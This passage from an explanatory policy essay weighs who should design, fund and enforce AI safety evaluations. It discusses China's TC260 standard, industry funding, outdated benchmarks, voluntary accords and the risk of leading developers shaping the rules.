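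The UK wants to use its G20 presidency to form what The National calls "a regulatory coalition of the willing". Prime Minister Andy Burnham was due to outline his ideas at a G20 meeting in Florida in December. A coalition could spread a common standard to countries that have no institute of their own, but its members would first have to agree on one.

China has set more specific testing requirements than anything in SB 53. TC260, its national committee for cybersecurity standards, circulated a draft standard for generative AI services in October 2023 and finalized it in February 2024. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must answer at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000 acceptably. However, each provider writes its own questions, so pass rates can't be compared across providers, and the questions mainly concern prohibited content such as discrimination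 and political subversion. TC260's 2025 governance framework covers weapons knowledge and loss of control but doesn't specify how developers should test for them.

A single worldwide standard looks unlikely for now. China doesn't belong to the institutes' network, and it has led 29 countries in founding a separate World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to the Center for AI Safety.

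### Choosing between the routes

Public authorities have the best claim to independence because they don't need the companies' money. They can still have political interests. The American administration that would oversee a standards body, for example, has praised the industry's "self-policing". Industry funding alone need not disqualify a standards body, since American brokerage firms fund FINRA, which regulates them. It becomes dangerous if the companies can also choose the body's staff, its tests and what it publishes, and nobody can overrule them.

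Outside auditors and evaluators have a similar problem. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking who will pay evaluators and how they will support themselves. The report also says that OpenAI dismissed three employees, citing violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If the two are right, staff may be afraid to talk even to evaluators who have a contract.

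Hassabis argued that industry would have to provide most of the funding if the body was to hire top technical staff and pay for computing power. That is a fair point, because AISI's harder tests need specialists and a legislature couldn't write such tests. But the industry could fund the body through a compulsory fee, so the need for its money doesn't mean it should be in charge.

The best argument against writing specific tests into law is that they go out of date quickly. OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and first rated one Critical in September, and several well-known hacking tests became too easy in between. A legislature that had required Cybench in January would have been requiring a nearly useless test by the summer. The Accord moved faster, with auditors due three months after the signing, partly because it settled so little. A law could avoid going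 out of date by naming an organisation to choose the tests.

Voluntary arrangements are weakest on coverage. The Accord leaves out Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and every Chinese developer, and the September talks involved only three companies. Readers most need results from the developers that publish least. Laws can cover those developers if they are large enough and do business in the EU or California, as the complaint about Grok 4.5 suggests, but someone still has to enforce the laws. Open-weight models are easier to cover because an institute can test them without asking permission.

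Smaller companies have reason to worry that the leading developers will write the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but questions who gets to write them and whom they protect. Cohere competes with those companies and has published a framework without capability thresholds, so Gomez has an interest in lighter rules. But the risk exists whatever his motives, because companies that helped design secret tests might know what was in them, while their competitors would not. They could also favour requirements they already meet and a new company would find expensive.

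Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has likewise warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition. In August, OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A company can sincerely want stricter rules and still prefer the ones that suit it. SB 53 reduces this problem by applying the most expensive duties only to large developers. Giving academics, small companies and open-weight developers a vote on the tests would reduce it further.

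The best arrangement would probably combine a law requiring every large developer to submit its models, a public institute or supervised industry body to choose and update the tests, and a fee on developers to pay for the work. The tester would also need the power to publish its scores. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that someone must also be able to make a company fix the problems the tests find, or evaluation risks "ending up as a checkbox exercise".

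None of this is likely to happen quickly. As a smaller step under existing laws, the AI Office and the states could recommend one reporting form, such as STREAM's, for the assessments that developers already have to describe. Readers could then tell whether the tests match, though the form wouldn't make them match.
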